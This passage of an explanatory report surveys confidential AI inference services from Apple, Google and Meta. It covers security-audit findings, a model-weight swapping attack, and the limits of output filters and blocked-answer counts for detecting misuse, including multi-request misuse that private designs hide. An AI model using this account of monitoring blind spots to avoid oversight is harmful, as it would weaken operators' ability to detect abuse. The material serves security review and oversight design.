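In *PCC* (2024), written when Apple announced the design, the security company Trail of Bits called it far better than many others. The company also described its own attack, which swaps a model's weights as a program loads them. Apple protects its model files from alteration the same way it protects its code, which should help prevent such a swap.

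Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google runs the machines, but Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop side-channel attacks. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one supplier's key should not be enough to fake an attestation. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. It also promised researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, which would go further than software running on a Mac.

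### Google's service, as its reviewers saw it

Google's *Private AI Compute* announcement describes the company's equivalent service, which Pixel phones use for timely suggestions and summaries of recordings. A request first passes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Google. Enclaves in Google's data centres then pass it to the company's own AI chips, which run the model.

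*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group, in which ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days. Part of the review concerned what staff can see after a crash. Engineers normally examine a copy of the crashed program's memory, which here could include someone's messages. Google had switched off these copies. The reviewers did not have permission to check this directly, so they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the three programs that it said were the only ones to handle users' raw data, and saw no copy appear.

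The reviewers noticed, however, that Google's crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages. Google replied that it keeps only the fixed text of messages written while a program handles user data. If a program tried to record "could not summarise: lunch at noon", only the words "could not summarise" would remain. Google acknowledged that a bug could defeat this filter, although it has automated tests to catch such bugs. The reviewers recommended that outside auditors evaluate the logging rules.

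Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and the rest lower. One of the three contradicts Google's claim, in its description of the service, that picking out one user's data is computationally infeasible. They found that the timing of messages might identify a user, especially when few other people are using the service. They considered the attack difficult, but thought that a lone employee could conceivably attempt it and would probably escape notice. Google answered that its many users create enough noise to hide any one of them.

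Google, like Apple, publishes a short fingerprint of each program. But at the time of the review, only Google and auditors it gave access to its internal systems could check whether anyone had compromised the service's components. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The reviewers were also unsure whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security. If it did not, someone could change how a program behaves without changing its fingerprint.

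Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a dishonest employee, but not against Google itself. A central Google system authorises the programs that handle user data, so the company could authorise a modified program that copies the data elsewhere. The reviewers considered using secure multi-party computation to divide the computation among independent companies, so that no single company could copy the data this way, but judged it far too slow for modern AI.

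Operators sometimes disclose weaknesses in their own systems. Google warns developers that the preview version of Encrypted Zone, a separate toolkit, does not control what programs write to their standard output and error streams. Google calls this a temporary security gap and plans to close it in the production version. Anyone building a private service with such a toolkit would need to check the protections in the release they use, as well as the design.

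### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them, but processing them with an AI model on Meta's servers would normally give Meta access too. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes a system that is meant to offer features such as message summaries without giving the company that access. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that nobody at Meta or WhatsApp can read the messages, and that independent researchers will be able to verify the system continuously. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that Meta now also uses the system for private conversations with its AI. Monitoring is more important for this use because a chatbot can do far more harm than a program that summarises messages.

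Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) explains that the guarantees should hold even against Meta's own engineers. Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on the review and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. One high-severity issue was that the attestation did not guarantee freshness, so a phone that couldn't tell how old an attestation was might accept one from a machine that had since changed. A less serious issue was that the app could record sensitive data on the user's phone, outside the enclave.

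Trail of Bits delivered two reports on Meta's fixes in April and May 2025, before the final public report in August. Different companies reviewed Meta's and Google's systems and examined different parts, so the number of serious findings does not show that Meta's system was less secure. For example, NCC Group's review of Google's service left out the platform based on AMD's enclave technology, while at least one Trail of Bits finding concerned that technology.

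NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries. The review covered the logs and metrics, the choice of model, and the instructions the model receives with each request. It also covered public proofs that fix both the software and those instructions, which could help an auditor detect hidden instructions.

### Detecting misuse and falling quality

A company that cannot read a model's answers can still have a program check them before they leave the enclave. Anderson and colleagues describe a set of enclaves in Google's service that checks each answer against company policy and looks for copyrighted material. WhatsApp checks its summaries with a second language model, called an output guard. Such filters can block a harmful answer without showing it to anyone, but staff cannot read the blocked answers to find out how often the filter is wrong.

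An operator could learn only a little about misuse by counting blocked answers. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 would produce harmful answers. The filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful answers and mistakenly blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, so it blocks 900 + 4,995 = 5,895 answers. If the number of harmful requests doubles, the total rises to 1,800 + 4,990 = 6,790. It would rise to about the same level if misuse stayed constant and the filter's error rate on harmless answers increased to 0.59 per cent, so the operator could not tell from the total which had happened. And if users found a way to disguise harmful requests, the filter might block fewer answers while misuse increased.

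Misuse spread over several requests is even harder to detect. Someone planning an attack might ask a series of questions that each look harmless. An ordinary AI company can search an account's history for such patterns. Google's private service is designed to prevent this. Its sessions are short, and two requests cannot be linked to the same person. The service does limit how many requests a device can make, which can stop someone from flooding it but not from asking a few dangerous questions. To enforce the limit, a separate server checks the device and gives it an anonymous token, which the device uses to make its request.

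More detailed measurements would make monitoring easier but weaken privacy, even if they exclude the text itself. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone who regularly submits unusually large documents could be identified from the size and timing of those requests alone.

Each kind of measurement can detect some problems and miss others:

| What the operator can measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
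|---|---|---|
| Size of requests and answers | Answers that suddenly become much shorter | Wrong answers of the usual length |
| Time taken | An overloaded or faulty service | A model that is fast but inaccurate |
| Number of blocked answers | A sudden change in use or in the filter | Harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Noisy totals calculated from the content | Falling quality across many users | A fault that affects few people |
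| Answers to the operator's own test prompts | Any change in those answers | Problems with requests that nobody thought to test |

Test prompts are the most direct substitute for reading users' conversations. The operator can send the same prompts every day and compare the new answers with saved ones. Sending them through the ordinary app also tests the filter and the instructions added to each request, but a change in the answers would not show which part of the service caused it.

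If someone reports harm, the user's phone may hold the only evidence, because the private servers delete the conversation. Apple device users can turn on a report that shows how Apple Intelligence processed their data. But someone who used the service to harm another person has no reason to hand over a record of it.

More capable models could face the same conflict. Irregular notes that a report from RAND, a research organisation, strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need protection from highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states. The main purpose is to stop the theft of weights, so a developer could still keep readable records of the prompts. If the developer hid the prompts too, it would be harder to notice a user seeking help with a weapon.

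### Who can open the model to a test

The companies that run these private services can at least test all of their models whole. This can also be possible when many participants train a model. Prime Intellect trains its INTELLECT language models on computers belonging to many participants, but it releases the complete finished weights, which give any auditor white-box access. A model whose parts nobody ever assembles can be tested only while every holder cooperates. An auditor cannot tell from the INTELLECT weights which participant introduced a fault, so access to them complements the checks during training.

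A regulator may have to demand access to models that remain closed. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model and to request access to it from its provider. A provider that has the whole model can comply by letting the Commission send test prompts to the model, even if it normally runs the model in a private service. It could not supply users' past conversations if its servers had already deleted them.

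A general-purpose language model with a U-shaped split would be harder to evaluate, because the Commission would need the data holder's help to obtain even one answer. Article 92 does not set out a procedure for a model with several holders. The retina model would probably fall outside the article because it performs one narrow task.

The EDPS guide to federated learning recommends ways to check the data holders' data and updates. But it is guidance from a privacy authority, and cannot by itself oblige a hospital to run its layers for a regulator's test. Before training begins, the developer could require this in its contract with the hospital, and also require the hospital to keep a copy of the layers used in each released version.
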